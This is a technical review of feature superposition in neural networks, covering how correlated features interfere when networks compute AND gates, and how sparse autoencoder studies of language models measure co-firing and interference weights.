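*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) reports a related effect in a toy autoencoder. With little weight decay, nearly all features had directions longer than ½. With strong weight decay, the number of such features fell to about the number of dimensions. This fits the idea that weight decay discourages a network from giving every feature a long direction. But counting long directions does not distinguish features the network has dropped from features it reads through their companions. In the projection of 10,000 words onto 200 dimensions, the squared lengths average 0.02, so a typical direction has a length of only about 0.14, well below ½.

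### Noise to filter or signal to use

In the standard account, interference is harmful, and a network keeps it small and filters it out. *Adversarial Concept Search* (2026) similarly argues that superposition in language models loses information in practice, and that the geometry of the active features can predict errors on new combinations of concepts.

Prieto and colleagues consider this account incomplete for realistic data. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) likewise distinguishes incidental interference from structural interference, in which the geometry reflects how concepts relate.

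The toy models of 2022 already showed both effects, in that correlated features sometimes had positive overlaps or merged. Prieto and colleagues attribute the difference in emphasis to the data. In the earlier experiments with correlated pairs, every principal component carried substantial variance, so a network that merged a pair could no longer tell its members apart. In text, a few components account for much of the variance across many words, and a network can keep those components without merging the words completely. Shi and colleagues also conclude that correlation alone doesn't determine the arrangement. Features that often fire together may need separate directions or support one another, depending on the data and the training objective.

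A single readout can use both a negative bias and constructive interference. Suppose "Christmas" has a direction of squared length 0.9 and a bias of −0.7, and a typical December text adds 0.7. The readout is then 0.9 when the word appears in such a text, 0 for the same text without the word, and 0.2 when the word appears alone. The 0.2 matches the experiment, and the other numbers are made up for illustration. The negative bias prevents false positives, and constructive interference makes up for the signal the bias removes.

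Prieto and colleagues do not give a full mathematical account of when each mechanism dominates. They use autoencoders with the same weights for storing and reading, and leave networks with separate weights to future work.

### When a feature fires without its companions

The example also shows the limit of constructive interference. For any fixed set of other active features, switching feature i on raises the input to its ReLU by exactly |wᵢ|². A ReLU never enlarges a difference, so the readout rises by at most |wᵢ|². This bound and its consequences below are calculations, not published results.

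If an ε guarantee covers some input both with and without feature i, the two readouts must differ by more than 1 − 2ε, so |wᵢ|² must be larger than 1 − 2ε. For ε = 0.1, that means a squared length above 0.8. If this applies to all m features, the squared weights add up to more than 0.8m, and nearly all of the reduction from sharing directions is lost. Separate readout weights do not avoid this large total, because the squared lengths of a readout and a direction add up to at least twice their overlap.

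The low-rank solution avoids this requirement only because its data never include such pairs of inputs. For the same reason, the earlier autoencoder for 500 blocks would miss a feature that fired alone. This matters for gates because computing x AND y requires distinguishing inputs where both x and y fire from inputs where only x fires.

Training on squared error favors inferring a feature from its companions, even when the inference is sometimes wrong. Suppose a network has no room to represent a feature and has to estimate it from a group of companions. In training, the feature is on in 80% of the inputs where the companions fire. The readout with the smallest error on those inputs is 0.8, with a mean squared error of 0.16, compared with 0.80 for a readout that stays at 0. But the readout would then exceed a threshold of ½ every time the companions fired, and 20% of those detections would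 be false.

If the feature is on in only 30% of such inputs in new data, the readout is still 0.8, so it falsely indicates the feature in 70% of them and the mean squared error rises to 0.46. Ignoring the feature would give an error of only 0.30. In general, inferring the feature from its companions gives a lower error than ignoring it only if the feature accompanies them at more than half the training rate (here, 40%).

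Information can still be present when a readout fails to recover it. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) tested recovery on inputs outside the training distribution. A method that inferred a sparse set of features separately for each input, using the true feature directions, was at least 97% accurate at every size tested. Linear probes identified the features much less accurately as superposition increased, even when trained with the true feature values.

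That kind of recovery requires combinations of directions to be distinct, as well as the individual directions. In the two-dimensional circle of months, the directions of January and March add up to 1.73 times the direction of February. A decoder that looks for the sparsest explanation and allows features to vary in strength would therefore output a strong February when only January and March are active.

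## Which arrangements would let a network compute gates on correlated features?

The arrangements that Prieto and colleagues found in autoencoders suit storage, but they may produce wrong gates when a feature fires without its companions.

A designer who knows which features form clusters has several options:

| Arrangement | How it limits errors | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Perpendicular directions within a cluster | members do not enter one another's readouts | almost none if clusters are small |
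| Overlaps of balanced sign | contributions to an outside readout add up to zero | one dimension per cluster |
| Separate neurons for features that fire together | members do not meet at the same neuron | extra neurons for gates within the cluster |
| A cluster detector | a neuron subtracts the expected error when the cluster fires | one neuron per cluster and many weights |
| Merging | one direction replaces the whole cluster | the differences between members |

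Except where a source is named, the figures in the comparison are illustrative calculations, not published results. They all concern computing gates.

### Overlap helps some gates and harms others

Take two features a and b that often fire together. Their directions have length one and an overlap of g. A gate for a AND b can use the sum of the two directions as its readout, which gives 1 + g when one feature is on and 2 + 2g when both are. The gap between these values is 1 + g. A longer readout vector also picks up more interference from unrelated features, so a fair comparison divides the gap by the vector's length, √(2 + 2g). The normalised gap is then

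√((1 + g)/2),

which rises from 0.71 at g = 0 to 0.87 at g = 0.5. The width needed against random interference is inversely proportional to the square of this gap, so the overlap reduces it by a third.

Let c be a feature outside the cluster whose direction is perpendicular to those of a and b. The gate a AND c should be off when b and c fire without a. If its readout is the sum of the directions of a and c, its value for this input is 1 + g, so the gate wrongly turns on when g exceeds 0.5 and the value passes the threshold of 3/2. The table gives the normalised gap between the lowest value for inputs that should turn the gate on and the highest value for inputs that should leave it off.

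| Gate | Readout | Normalised gap | g = 0 | g = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a AND b | a + b | √((1 + g)/2) | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| a AND NOT b | a − b | √((1 − g)/2) | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| a AND c | a + c | (1 − g)/√2 | 0.71 | 0.35 |
| a AND c | a corrected to ignore b, plus c | √((1 − g²)/(2 − g²)) | 0.71 | 0.65 |

The same overlap that helps a AND b doubles the width needed for a AND NOT b, the gate that detects when a fires without b, which usually fires with it. The overlap quadruples the width needed for a AND c when using the simple readout. Subtracting the part of a's readout that responds to b limits that increase to 17%.

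The benefit for a AND b also requires a threshold that suits the overlap. At g = 0.5, a single active feature gives 1.5, so the threshold has to move from 1.5 to 2.25. One of Li and colleagues' theorems covers gates of this kind, letting each gate set its weights and threshold from the lengths and angles of its own features' directions. For random directions, these gates need no less width than the best common rule to bring the expected number of wrong gates close to zero. Setting weights and thresholds separately for each gate could matter more in a cluster with large overlaps. But the theorem does not let a gate use other features' directions, which rules out the correction for a AND c.

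### Why pairs are a special case

In a larger cluster, the other members interfere even with the gates that overlap seemed to help. Suppose a and b belong to a cluster of 20 features in which every pair has overlap g. Each other active member adds 2g to the readout of a AND b. With b off and the remaining 19 members on, the readout is 1 + 37g. With only a and b on, it is 2 + 2g. A fixed threshold can separate these cases only if g is below 1/35, or 0.029. For a AND c, where c is outside the cluster, the limit is 1/19, or 0.053, but it drops to 0.026 if the threshold is set at 3/2.

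So positive overlap helps a gate only if the gate uses all the overlapping features. An AND of all 20 members does, and its normalised gap, √((1 + 19g)/20), rises from 0.22 at g = 0 to 0.38 at g = 0.1.

Correcting the readouts can make the other gates work. When all pairs overlap equally, a linear readout can count the active members and subtract g times that count, so that each member's readout depends only on that member. A corrected readout of a length-one signal picks up more squared interference from unrelated features than it would if the directions were perpendicular, about 7% more at g = 0.1 and about 90% more at g = 0.5.

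The correction does not reduce the cluster's interference with gates outside it. At g = 0.1, the sum of the 20 directions has a squared length of 58 instead of 20, so keeping that interference as low as it would be at g = 0 takes 2.9 times the width.

### Perpendicular directions and balanced signs

Perpendicular directions avoid both problems, and random directions can be made perpendicular with little adjustment. In 1,000 dimensions, 20 random directions are already nearly perpendicular. Making them exactly perpendicular requires removing the part of each direction that lies in the span of the others, which is on average about 2% of its squared length. This eliminates the interference in each member's readout, typically 0.14 when the whole cluster fires, and works equally well when only some members fire.

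Different clusters can still overlap, so the network can represent more features than it has dimensions. But the approach relies on most pairs of features never firing together. If every pair sometimes fired together, all m directions would have to be perpendicular, which takes m dimensions.

Perpendicular directions leave the cluster's effect on outside readouts at about 0.14, but balancing the signs of the overlaps can remove it. If an outside readout has ten overlaps of +0.032 with the cluster and ten of −0.032, the contributions cancel whenever all 20 members fire. The protection weakens when only some members fire. If a random half are on, typical interference is 0.07, compared with 0.10 for unrelated signs. If the active half is the ten features with positive overlaps, the readout is off by 0.32.

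Balancing the overlaps also uses up dimensions. Suppose 500 clusters share 1,000 dimensions and each feature's readout equals its direction. The overlaps balance for every outside feature only if the sum of each cluster's directions is perpendicular to every direction in the other clusters, and therefore to the other clusters' sums. The sums then occupy 500 dimensions, and all the differences between members share the remaining 500.

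### Keeping companions on separate neurons

Besides arranging directions in the activations, as in the options so far, a designer can choose which neurons each feature uses. In the earlier universal AND network with 1,000 inputs in 50 blocks of 20, around 90,000 gates gave wrong outputs when a single block fired, because the block's inputs shared many of the 10,000 neurons.

An alternative to random connections is to divide the 10,000 neurons at random into 20 groups of 500, separately for each block, and connect each member of the block to a different group. Each neuron then connects to exactly one member of every block. Two features from different blocks still share 25 neurons on average, the same number as before. But when only one block fires, in whole or in part, no neuron receives more than one active input. With a bias of −1, all the neurons output 0, and none of the 490,000 gates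 between blocks switches on by mistake.

With this arrangement, features in the same block no longer share any neurons, so the gates between them need extra neurons. With one neuron for each of the 190 pairs in a block, 50 blocks need 9,500 extra neurons, which almost doubles the size of the network. In general, m features in clusters of size n need m(n − 1)/2 extra neurons. That is more than the number of features when n exceeds 3, but far fewer than one for every pair of features in the network.

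In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit also route inputs to "computational channels", but they dedicate the channels to particular outputs, and the channels share neurons. They choose the channels based on which gates the network has to compute, not on which features fire together.

The separation works less well when activity comes from more than one block. If a whole block fires together with a single feature c from another block, every neuron connected to c receives two active inputs. The 960 gates that pair c with an idle feature in one of the other 48 blocks then read 1 instead of 0. If two whole blocks fire, every shared neuron receives exactly two active inputs and outputs 1 regardless of which two blocks they are, so the shared neurons carry no information about which gates should be on. If each block fires independently on 0.5% of inputs,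 two or more fire together on 2.6% of inputs.

### Detecting the cluster or merging it

A neuron that detects when a cluster fires can remove an error that appears only then, which a constant bias cannot do. Such a detector is easy to build because the full cluster gives a stronger signal than a single feature does. If 20 features have perpendicular directions, a length-one readout along their sum gives a signal of √20, or about 4.5, when they all fire. A single feature read along its own direction gives 1, and the typical interference from unrelated features is the same in both cases.

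A linear correction to the readout already cancels errors in stored features. The extra neuron becomes useful once the errors pass through a ReLU, because they are then no longer proportional to the cluster's contribution. In the universal AND network with random connections, a detector with a separate output weight for each gate could cancel all the errors that a block causes. For 50 blocks, this would take 50 neurons and about 25 million weights.

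These corrections work only for the firing patterns they were built for. Because of the ReLU, the errors from two blocks do not add up, so each of the 1,225 pairs of blocks would need its own correction. Partial firing is harder still to correct, since there are 184,756 ways for exactly half of a 20-feature block to be on.

At the opposite extreme, the network merges the whole cluster into a single direction of length one. The cluster's typical interference with outside readouts then falls from 0.14 to 0.03, and it counts as one active feature instead of 20, but the network can no longer tell its members apart. If each member is on 95% of the time when the cluster is active, independently of the others, a merged gate for a AND c is wrong on 5% of the inputs where the cluster and c are both active. A gate for a AND b is wrong on about 10% of the inputs where the cluster is active. If each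 member is on only 80% of the time, these error rates rise to 20% and 36%. A gate for a AND NOT b would never switch on.

For clusters whose members fire in varying combinations, perpendicular directions are the best starting point. They require few resources, do not depend on which members fire, and can be combined with separate neurons or a detector. Merging the members makes sense only if no gate needs to distinguish them.

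### What training finds for universal AND

Would a network learn any of these arrangements? The closest experiment to the universal AND constructions uses inputs without clusters. In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained a network to compute the AND of all 4,950 pairs of 100 boolean inputs, using one layer of 1,000 ReLU neurons followed by a linear readout. Exactly three randomly chosen inputs were on in each example, so the inputs were independent apart from the fixed total. Each input had its own dimension and each gate its own output, so only the neurons were shared. The loss gave equal total weight to gates with zero, one and two inputs on, because gates with none on would otherwise have dominated it.

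Every neuron in the trained network connected to every input, whereas Hänni and colleagues used sparse connections. Each connection had one of two weights, typically 0.1 for about three-quarters of the inputs and −0.25 for the rest. The readout of a pair adds the outputs of neurons that give both inputs the same weight and subtracts the rest, much as in the earlier construction from random weights. Even with 4,950 neurons, enough for one per gate, training spread each gate over the whole layer.

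Newgas estimates that, ignoring logarithmic factors, the error variance grows as k²/d in the learned, dense circuit and as k/√d in the sparse construction, so the learned circuit is more accurate when few inputs are on. When the first layer was frozen at random weights, training produced a similar pattern of readouts, and the two-valued weights improved the loss only by a constant factor.

This estimate treats the contributions of other inputs as independent noise, which the random sampling justifies. If a cluster of 20 inputs fired together, their contributions would partly cancel at each neuron, much as with balanced signs, because the two weights nearly average out to zero. But with the typical weights above, their sum would still be around 0.7 in size, several times the contribution of either input to a gate, and it would be the same each time the cluster fired. Averaging over neurons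 reduces the resulting error in a gate's readout, but averaging over inputs does not.

A large cluster might also prevent the circuit from forming. When ten or more of the 100 inputs were on, the networks began to learn cruder solutions, especially if they had no more neurons than inputs. One of these solutions only added up the gate's inputs, giving about 0.4 for each one that was on.

### A low loss is not proof of computation in superposition

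A network can also beat an obvious baseline without computing more functions than it has neurons. Braun and colleagues introduced a model that appeared to compute 100 ReLU functions, one for each input, with 50 neurons. The inputs were independent, each usually zero and otherwise drawn uniformly from −1 to 1. The trained network had a lower error than the baseline, a network that computes 50 of the functions perfectly and ignores the others. The baseline's average squared error is 0.0833 per function, after adjusting for how often inputs are nonzero.

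Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to an unintended effect of the model's design. The inputs passed through an embedding whose directions overlapped slightly, and a connection around the neurons carried the overlaps to the output. In effect, each target contained small amounts of the other inputs. When Bhagat and colleagues removed this mixing, the network no longer beat the baseline on sparse inputs. When they trained a network with the mixing and then continued training without it, the loss soon returned to the baseline. The advantage grew with the strength of the mixing up to a point, and the trained neurons mostly read from and wrote to the 50 directions where the mixing was strongest.

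Correlated inputs could lead researchers to think a network computes a gate when it doesn't. If b is on in 95% of the inputs where a is on, a network that reports a AND b whenever a is on will be right on 95% of those inputs without computing the AND. Researchers would have to test the network on inputs where a is on and b is off to detect this shortcut.

Computation in superposition may still emerge in the same task under a different loss. In *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed the mixing and trained the network on the mean fourth power of the error instead of its square. They again used 100 inputs and 50 neurons, and each input was nonzero with probability 0.02, independently of the others. With squared error, the network learned only half of the functions. With the fourth power, it learned all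 100 about equally well, and the baseline's loss was about 28 times the network's.

Each input strongly activated five to seven neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 inputs. To test whether the choice of neurons mattered, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim built networks from codes that specify which neurons each input uses. With random codes, the loss was 1.7 to 1.9 times that of the trained network. After they rearranged the codes so that pairs of inputs shared as few neurons as possible, the lowest loss was 1.12 times that of the trained network.

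Since the inputs were independent, that procedure treated all pairs of inputs alike. With clusters, it would make sense to minimise sharing first among inputs that fire together, as in the scheme with separate neurons. The choice of loss may also matter even more with clusters. For the earlier 20-feature cluster with random signs, firing as a block leaves the mean squared interference unchanged but makes its mean fourth power 37 times as large. Training on the fourth power would therefore penalise the cluster's errors far more heavily.

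### Gates trained on inputs that fire together

*Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025), by Adler, Alistarh and Shavit, comes closest to addressing the question of clusters. They trained networks to compute boolean formulas and looked for codes in the learned weights, meaning patterns that show which neurons each input uses. In one experiment, the formula was an OR of several two-input ANDs, and the network learned the ANDs in its first layer and the OR in its second.

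Adler, Alistarh and Shavit could reconstruct the formula from the first layer's weights alone. For each input, they listed the absolute values of its weights to each neuron and found the other input with the most similar list. With enough training data, the two were almost always inputs to the same AND gate. The method worked for a range of formula and layer sizes. Training had thus placed the inputs of a gate on largely the same neurons, as in the universal AND construction.

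Adler, Alistarh and Shavit also ran experiments with correlated inputs. Some examples turned on all the inputs of one AND together, and another experiment turned on six inputs within a stretch of eight neighbouring positions. But they did not vary the strength of the correlation. When the inputs that fire together also feed the same gate, it is impossible to tell whether they share neurons because they fire together or because they feed that gate.

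No published experiment appears to have trained gates on positively correlated inputs while varying the correlation. Evidence on learned gates therefore comes from inputs that are independent or correlated in one fixed way.

### An experiment that varies the correlation

The universal AND task used by Newgas would be a good starting point. Its 100 inputs could be split into 20 clusters of five, with each input on in 3% of examples, so that an average of three are on per example. In each example, each cluster has a shared value that is on with probability 0.03. Each input copies its cluster's shared value with probability √ρ, and otherwise gets its own value with the same 3% chance of being on. Any two inputs in a cluster then have correlation ρ, and changing ρ doesn't affect how often each input is on.

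Raising ρ also makes the number of active inputs vary more. At ρ = 0.5, the average is still three, but the variance is three times as large as with independent inputs. The researchers could separate this effect from that of the clusters by training a second set of networks on examples generated in the same way, but with the 100 inputs shuffled at random in each example. Shuffling keeps the number of active inputs but leaves no fixed clusters.

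The loss would also need weights that compensate for how often each gate is on. At ρ = 0.5, a gate within a cluster should be on in 1.5% of examples, 17 times as often as a gate between clusters, so training without these weights would favour gates within clusters. Comparing squared error with the fourth power of the error would show whether penalising large errors more heavily leads to a different arrangement.

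The researchers should then measure errors for each gate and each cluster, because an average over all gates would hide failures concentrated in a few of them. A cluster of five has only 32 firing patterns, so they could run every pattern through the network, including those in which one member fires alone, and check all 4,950 gates. Systematic interference would appear as a few gates that fail nearly every time a cluster fires. The gates include 200 that join inputs in the same cluster and 4,750 that join inputs in different clusters. Comparing the weights for these two groups would show whether inputs share neurons because they fire together or because a gate joins them.

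A further version could put the inputs in superposition, first along fixed random directions and later along learned ones. With learned directions, the researchers should measure correlations in the activations that the gates read. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) reports that in image classifiers, the correlations that matter are among the representations at that point in the network, not among the input classes.

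If errors rose with ρ in the clustered networks but not in the shuffled ones, the recurring clusters would be the cause. If errors rose equally in both, the cause would be the larger number of inputs that are sometimes on at once. If errors fell with ρ in the clustered networks, even on inputs where one member of a cluster fires alone, training would have found an arrangement that exploits the clusters and still computes the gates.

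## Do features in language models fire in clusters, and can the resulting error be measured?

In an experiment with artificial inputs, researchers choose which features fire together. In a language model they first have to find the features, usually with a sparse autoencoder. This network takes an activation vector a from the model and approximates it as

a ≈ b + h₁u₁ + h₂u₂ + …,

where b is a constant vector, and each unit j has a fixed direction uⱼ and a strength hⱼ that is zero on most inputs. There are usually many more units than dimensions. Training reduces the reconstruction error while limiting how many units are on at once. Researchers then treat each unit as an estimate of one feature. Most of the resulting evidence concerns how models represent features, not how they compute gates.

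### Features that fire in the same passage

Li, Michaud and colleagues measured co-firing in Gemma-2-2b, a small language model from Google, in *The Geometry of Concepts* (2024). They ran 50,000 documents through the model and recorded which of about 16,000 units in layer 12 fired. An average of 41 fired at each token (a word or word fragment). They divided the text into blocks of 256 tokens and counted two units as firing together if both fired anywhere in the same block.

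Their most informative measure was the phi coefficient, the correlation between two on/off variables:

phi = (p₁₂ − p₁p₂) / √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Here p₁ and p₂ are the fractions of blocks in which each unit fires, and p₁₂ is the fraction in which both do. Using phi to sort the units into two clusters gave one that was active on code and mathematics and another that was active on English text. Sorting them into three mainly split the English cluster into one active on short messages and dialogue and one active on long scientific papers.

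Units that fired together also tended to have similar directions. Li, Michaud and colleagues clustered the units again, using only the overlaps between their directions, and the resulting clusters matched the co-firing clusters at a level 954 standard deviations above chance. A classifier could also predict a unit's co-firing cluster from its direction, with an accuracy 74 standard deviations above that for random directions. These figures rule out chance but do not measure the strength of the association, because with 16,000 units even a weak association can be many standard deviations from zero.

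Co-firing within a block also says little about interference, which arises between features that are on in the same activation vector, and so at the same token. Suppose two features fire only in code, which makes up 10% of blocks, and each is on at 1% of the tokens there, independently of the other. Each then appears in 92% of code blocks, and their phi coefficient over blocks is 0.92. Over tokens, it is 0.009. (This is an illustrative calculation, not a published result.)

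Embedding models avoid this problem because they turn a whole text into a single vector. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, trained autoencoders on two such models. For one model, they used the correlations among 131,072 autoencoder units to extract 114,762 pairs of features. Each pair has a general feature and a more specific one that accompanies it, such as "Food" and "Potatoes". Features therefore often fire together within one vector in that model. But these are pairs rather than clusters of 20, and the vectors are the model's final output rather than activations that later layers use.

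### Similar directions and similar firing

Measuring when units fire is no substitute for measuring their directions, or vice versa. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* that two units can have identical directions and never fire together, or perpendicular directions and always fire together, even if the autoencoders reconstruct every activation exactly. The first case arises when one feature is split between two units that fire on different inputs.

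They also give a formula that combines the two measurements. If every direction has length one, the average squared length of the units' combined contribution is

Σ E[hⱼ²] + 2 Σ E[hᵢhⱼ] (uᵢ · uⱼ),

where E means the average over inputs and the second sum runs over pairs of different units. Each term in that sum multiplies co-firing by overlap. Dividing the whole expression by the first sum would give a simple measure for a cluster, although Suvorikova and colleagues use the formula for a different purpose, comparing autoencoders. The ratio is 1 for perpendicular directions and 2.9 for the earlier 20-feature cluster with overlaps of 0.1.

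Even this ratio describes only the activations, and later layers may read them along other directions. Suvorikova and colleagues show that if everything after the activations is linear, two perpendicular directions can have the same effect on the output. Overlaps with a single target feature can also mislead. *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026) points out that two features that each overlap little with a target feature in a later layer can still switch it on together.

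*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) compared pairs of units, one from each of two autoencoders of different sizes trained on the language model GPT-2. Among pairs whose directions overlapped by more than 0.5, similarity of direction explained 87% of the variance in similarity of firing. Many of these pairs were probably two estimates of the same feature, so the result does not show how distinct features within one model behave.

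The units themselves are also uncertain:

- Autoencoders that differ only in their random starting point learn partly different units, as Paulo and Belrose found in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025). A cluster found in one run may be missing from the next.
- A unit can have the right direction and almost never fire, because other units win the competition to be on. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) argues that only an intervention can reveal this.
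- Several units may jointly represent one feature with more than one dimension, such as a position on a circle. Engels and colleagues used clusters of units to search for such features in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024). Overlap within such a group is part of the representation and need not be interference.

### Overlap that comes from the autoencoder

The directions an autoencoder learns can also overlap when the model's own directions do not. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) demonstrated this in *Sparse but Wrong* with five features whose true directions were perpendicular in a 20-dimensional space. Each feature was on in 40% of inputs, so an average of two were on at once. One feature had a correlation of +0.4 with each of the other four, which were uncorrelated with one another.

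The autoencoder recovered all five directions when it was allowed an average of two active units. When training started from the correct solution with the limit lowered to 1.8, the units for the four features other than A each acquired a positive component of A's direction, but no component of one another's. With a correlation of −0.4, the component of A's direction was negative, and with no correlation there was no mixing. The mixing grew as the correlation became stronger or the limit tighter.

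The proof uses two perpendicular features and an autoencoder that can switch on only one unit at a time. In one example, feature 1 fires alone on 40% of inputs, both features fire on another 40%, and neither fires on the rest. If the units point in the features' true directions, the autoencoder misses one feature whenever both fire. If the second unit instead points halfway between the two features, the autoencoder reconstructs every input exactly, using the first unit for feature 1 alone and the second for both features together.

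A researcher who mistook the units in that solution (worked out here from their example) for features would get both measurements wrong. The features have perpendicular directions and fire together on 40% of inputs, whereas the units' directions overlap by 0.71 and the units never fire together.

The same incentive appears in a larger toy model with 50 perpendicular features, of which an average of 11 are on at once. When limited to five active units, the trained autoencoder had a mean squared error of 2.73, while one built from the true directions had an error of 4.88. All of the trained units were wrong to some extent. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso allowed 18 active units, the autoencoder also mixed features but learned many of them correctly.

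To find a suitable limit for real models, they measured the average size of the overlap between units. In the toy models, this average was smallest when the limit matched the true number of active features. In two small language models, Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, it rose sharply when the limit fell below about 200 active units. Autoencoders with limits near 200 also did best on a set of more than 100 classification tasks that use only a few units at a time.

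In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues used an autoencoder with an average of 41 active units on a layer of Gemma-2-2b. On the same layer, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found the smallest overlaps at 200 or more active units. The right number depends on the autoencoder's size and type, so 200 is not an exact target. Still, some of the match between co-firing and direction in *The Geometry of Concepts* could come from the autoencoder. An autoencoder could not have caused the word clusters in the bag-of-words model described earlier, because the researchers knew those features in advance.

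Choosing the limit that minimises overlap does not show how much the model's own features overlap. If related features really do have similar directions, this procedure may favour an autoencoder whose directions are less similar than the model's. The classification tasks are a separate check, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report that the two measures agree imperfectly, especially at high limits. They consider the overlap measure better at ruling out limits that are clearly too low than at finding the best one.

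### Features that always fire together

Even a perfect autoencoder could not separate features that always fire together at the same strength. If x and y are such features, the activations contain only the sum of their directions, φₓ + φᵧ. Adding any vector to φₓ and subtracting it from φᵧ leaves every activation unchanged, so the overlap between x and y has no definite value until some input contains one without the other. Until then, x AND y is also the same as x, so no gate would need to distinguish them.

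Peng and colleagues state conditions under which the features are identifiable. Each activation vector must be a sum of at most k feature directions with nonnegative strengths, and no combination of up to 2k directions may come close to cancelling. Across the inputs, the strengths of every set of k features must also vary enough that no finite number of lower-dimensional subspaces contains them all.

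Under these conditions, any dictionary with the same m and k that reproduces every activation exactly has the same features, apart from their order. A dictionary with fewer features would need at least 2k of them active for some inputs. Boolean features do not meet the last condition when k is 2 or more, because each set of active features gives a single point instead of a range of strengths, so the theorem does not cover them. They may still be identifiable for other reasons.

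A second theorem covers autoencoders that are too small to hold every feature and that reconstruct the activations only approximately. It guarantees that they recover the most common features if, whenever one feature is on, any other has at least some fixed probability of being off. Clusters of features that always fire together violate this assumption.

So do general features that are on whenever a more specific one is, such as "Food" and "Potatoes". For these, Peng and colleagues prove that an autoencoder can still recover when each feature fires, but not a unique direction. If zₚ and z꜀ are the strengths of the general and the specific feature, then for any λ ≥ 0

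zₚφₚ + z꜀φ꜀ = (zₚ + λz꜀)φₚ + z꜀(φ꜀ − λφₚ).

Both sides describe the same activations with the same features on. If φₚ and φ꜀ are perpendicular unit vectors, setting λ = 1 gives the specific feature a new direction whose cosine with φₚ is −0.71. For such pairs, a measured overlap can depend as much on how the activations are described as on the model.

Larger autoencoders seem to separate some mixtures. Peng and colleagues compared the directions of units that detect different two-letter prefixes beginning with "a". The median cosine between them was 0.144 in an autoencoder with about 32,000 units and 0.008 in one with 131,072. The larger one also had twice as many active units, so size alone may not explain the drop. The comparison shows that related features can have nearly perpendicular directions, but it does not test features that fire together, because different prefixes exclude one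 another.

### Errors traced to single weights

Interventions measure the effects of interference more directly. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025), an informal note from the AI company Anthropic, studies the effective weight from one feature to another, which is the overlap between the second feature's readout and the first feature's direction. By one of its definitions, a weight is interference if removing it does not raise the loss.

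One toy model had two sets of 100 features, and each input activated two features from the same set. The model only had to store and recover its inputs. The weights between the sets, some of which were strongly negative, varied more than those within a set. This fits the earlier finding that features that never fire together can share a dimension.

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, applied the loss test to a trained one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. In one example, the model has to predict "E" after the token "IN" in "ACETYLCHOLINE", but the largest direct weight from "IN" to any output favours "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training data. This weight therefore adds the same error to the "utions" output every time "IN" occurs, and whenever the error affects the prediction, it makes the prediction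 worse.

This error recurs in a model's computation, but a single token causes it rather than a cluster. Its practical effect is small because other contributions outweigh it. Turner and colleagues measured how much each weight changes the model's predictions, for better or worse. The weight to "utions" scored about a thousand times lower than the most influential weights from "IN". Across a sample from the whole model, the most influential weights all helped, and the most influential helpful weight in each group was at least ten times as influential as any harmful one.

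Training appears to limit the effect of the most harmful weights, as expected if it corrects errors that raise the loss. But removing one weight at a time can miss the harm done by a cluster of features. In the earlier example with aligned signs, 20 features together raised an inactive feature's readout to 0.63. Removing any one of their contributions leaves the readout at 0.60, still above the threshold of ½. At least five must be removed to correct the answer.

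Many overlaps between features may never matter because the features do not fire together. Turner and colleagues recall that in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much larger model, many weights connected features that never fired together in millions of tokens. A test for systematic interference can therefore start with groups of features that do fire together.

### Separating harm from useful association

Such a test would remove a whole cluster's contribution to one readout and leave its contributions to all other readouts in place. Switching the features off altogether would also remove information that the rest of the model uses, so a change in the output would be hard to interpret.

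For a readout with a squared-error loss, a short calculation shows what to expect. Suppose the cluster adds c to the readout each time it fires, and that without this contribution the readout would fall short of its correct value by μ on average on those inputs. The contribution then changes the mean squared error on those inputs by

c² − 2cμ.

If the cluster carries no information that the readout lacks, μ is zero and any contribution increases the error. A contribution of c = 0.63 adds 0.40. If the readout would otherwise fall short by 0.5, the same contribution reduces the error by 0.23. The interference is harmful in the first case and a useful association in the second, even though the cluster's directions and firing patterns may be identical in both. In a language model, researchers could measure the change in prediction loss instead of using this formula.

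Researchers should also report separate results for inputs where the cluster fires without the target feature, because a lower average loss can hide false positives on those inputs. To check that the errors recur, they could split the text in half and see whether the cluster disturbs the same readouts in both halves. To test whether co-firing matters, they could compare removing the cluster with removing equally large groups of features that fire equally often, but not together. Repeating the test with several autoencoders and several limits on active units would show whether the clusters depend on the autoencoder or its settings.

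The small transformer would be a convenient place to start because its outputs are known tokens, so at least the targets would not depend on an autoencoder. It also contains something close to an AND gate, a feature Turner and colleagues describe that fires strongly on line breaks within repeated blocks of declarations in computer code. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, which signals this context at both line breaks and other white space, but negative weights from the other white-space tokens keep the feature mostly off at those tokens. One could test whether a cluster of co-firing features disturbs the gate itself by removing the cluster's contribution before the feature's threshold is applied, then counting missed and false activations.
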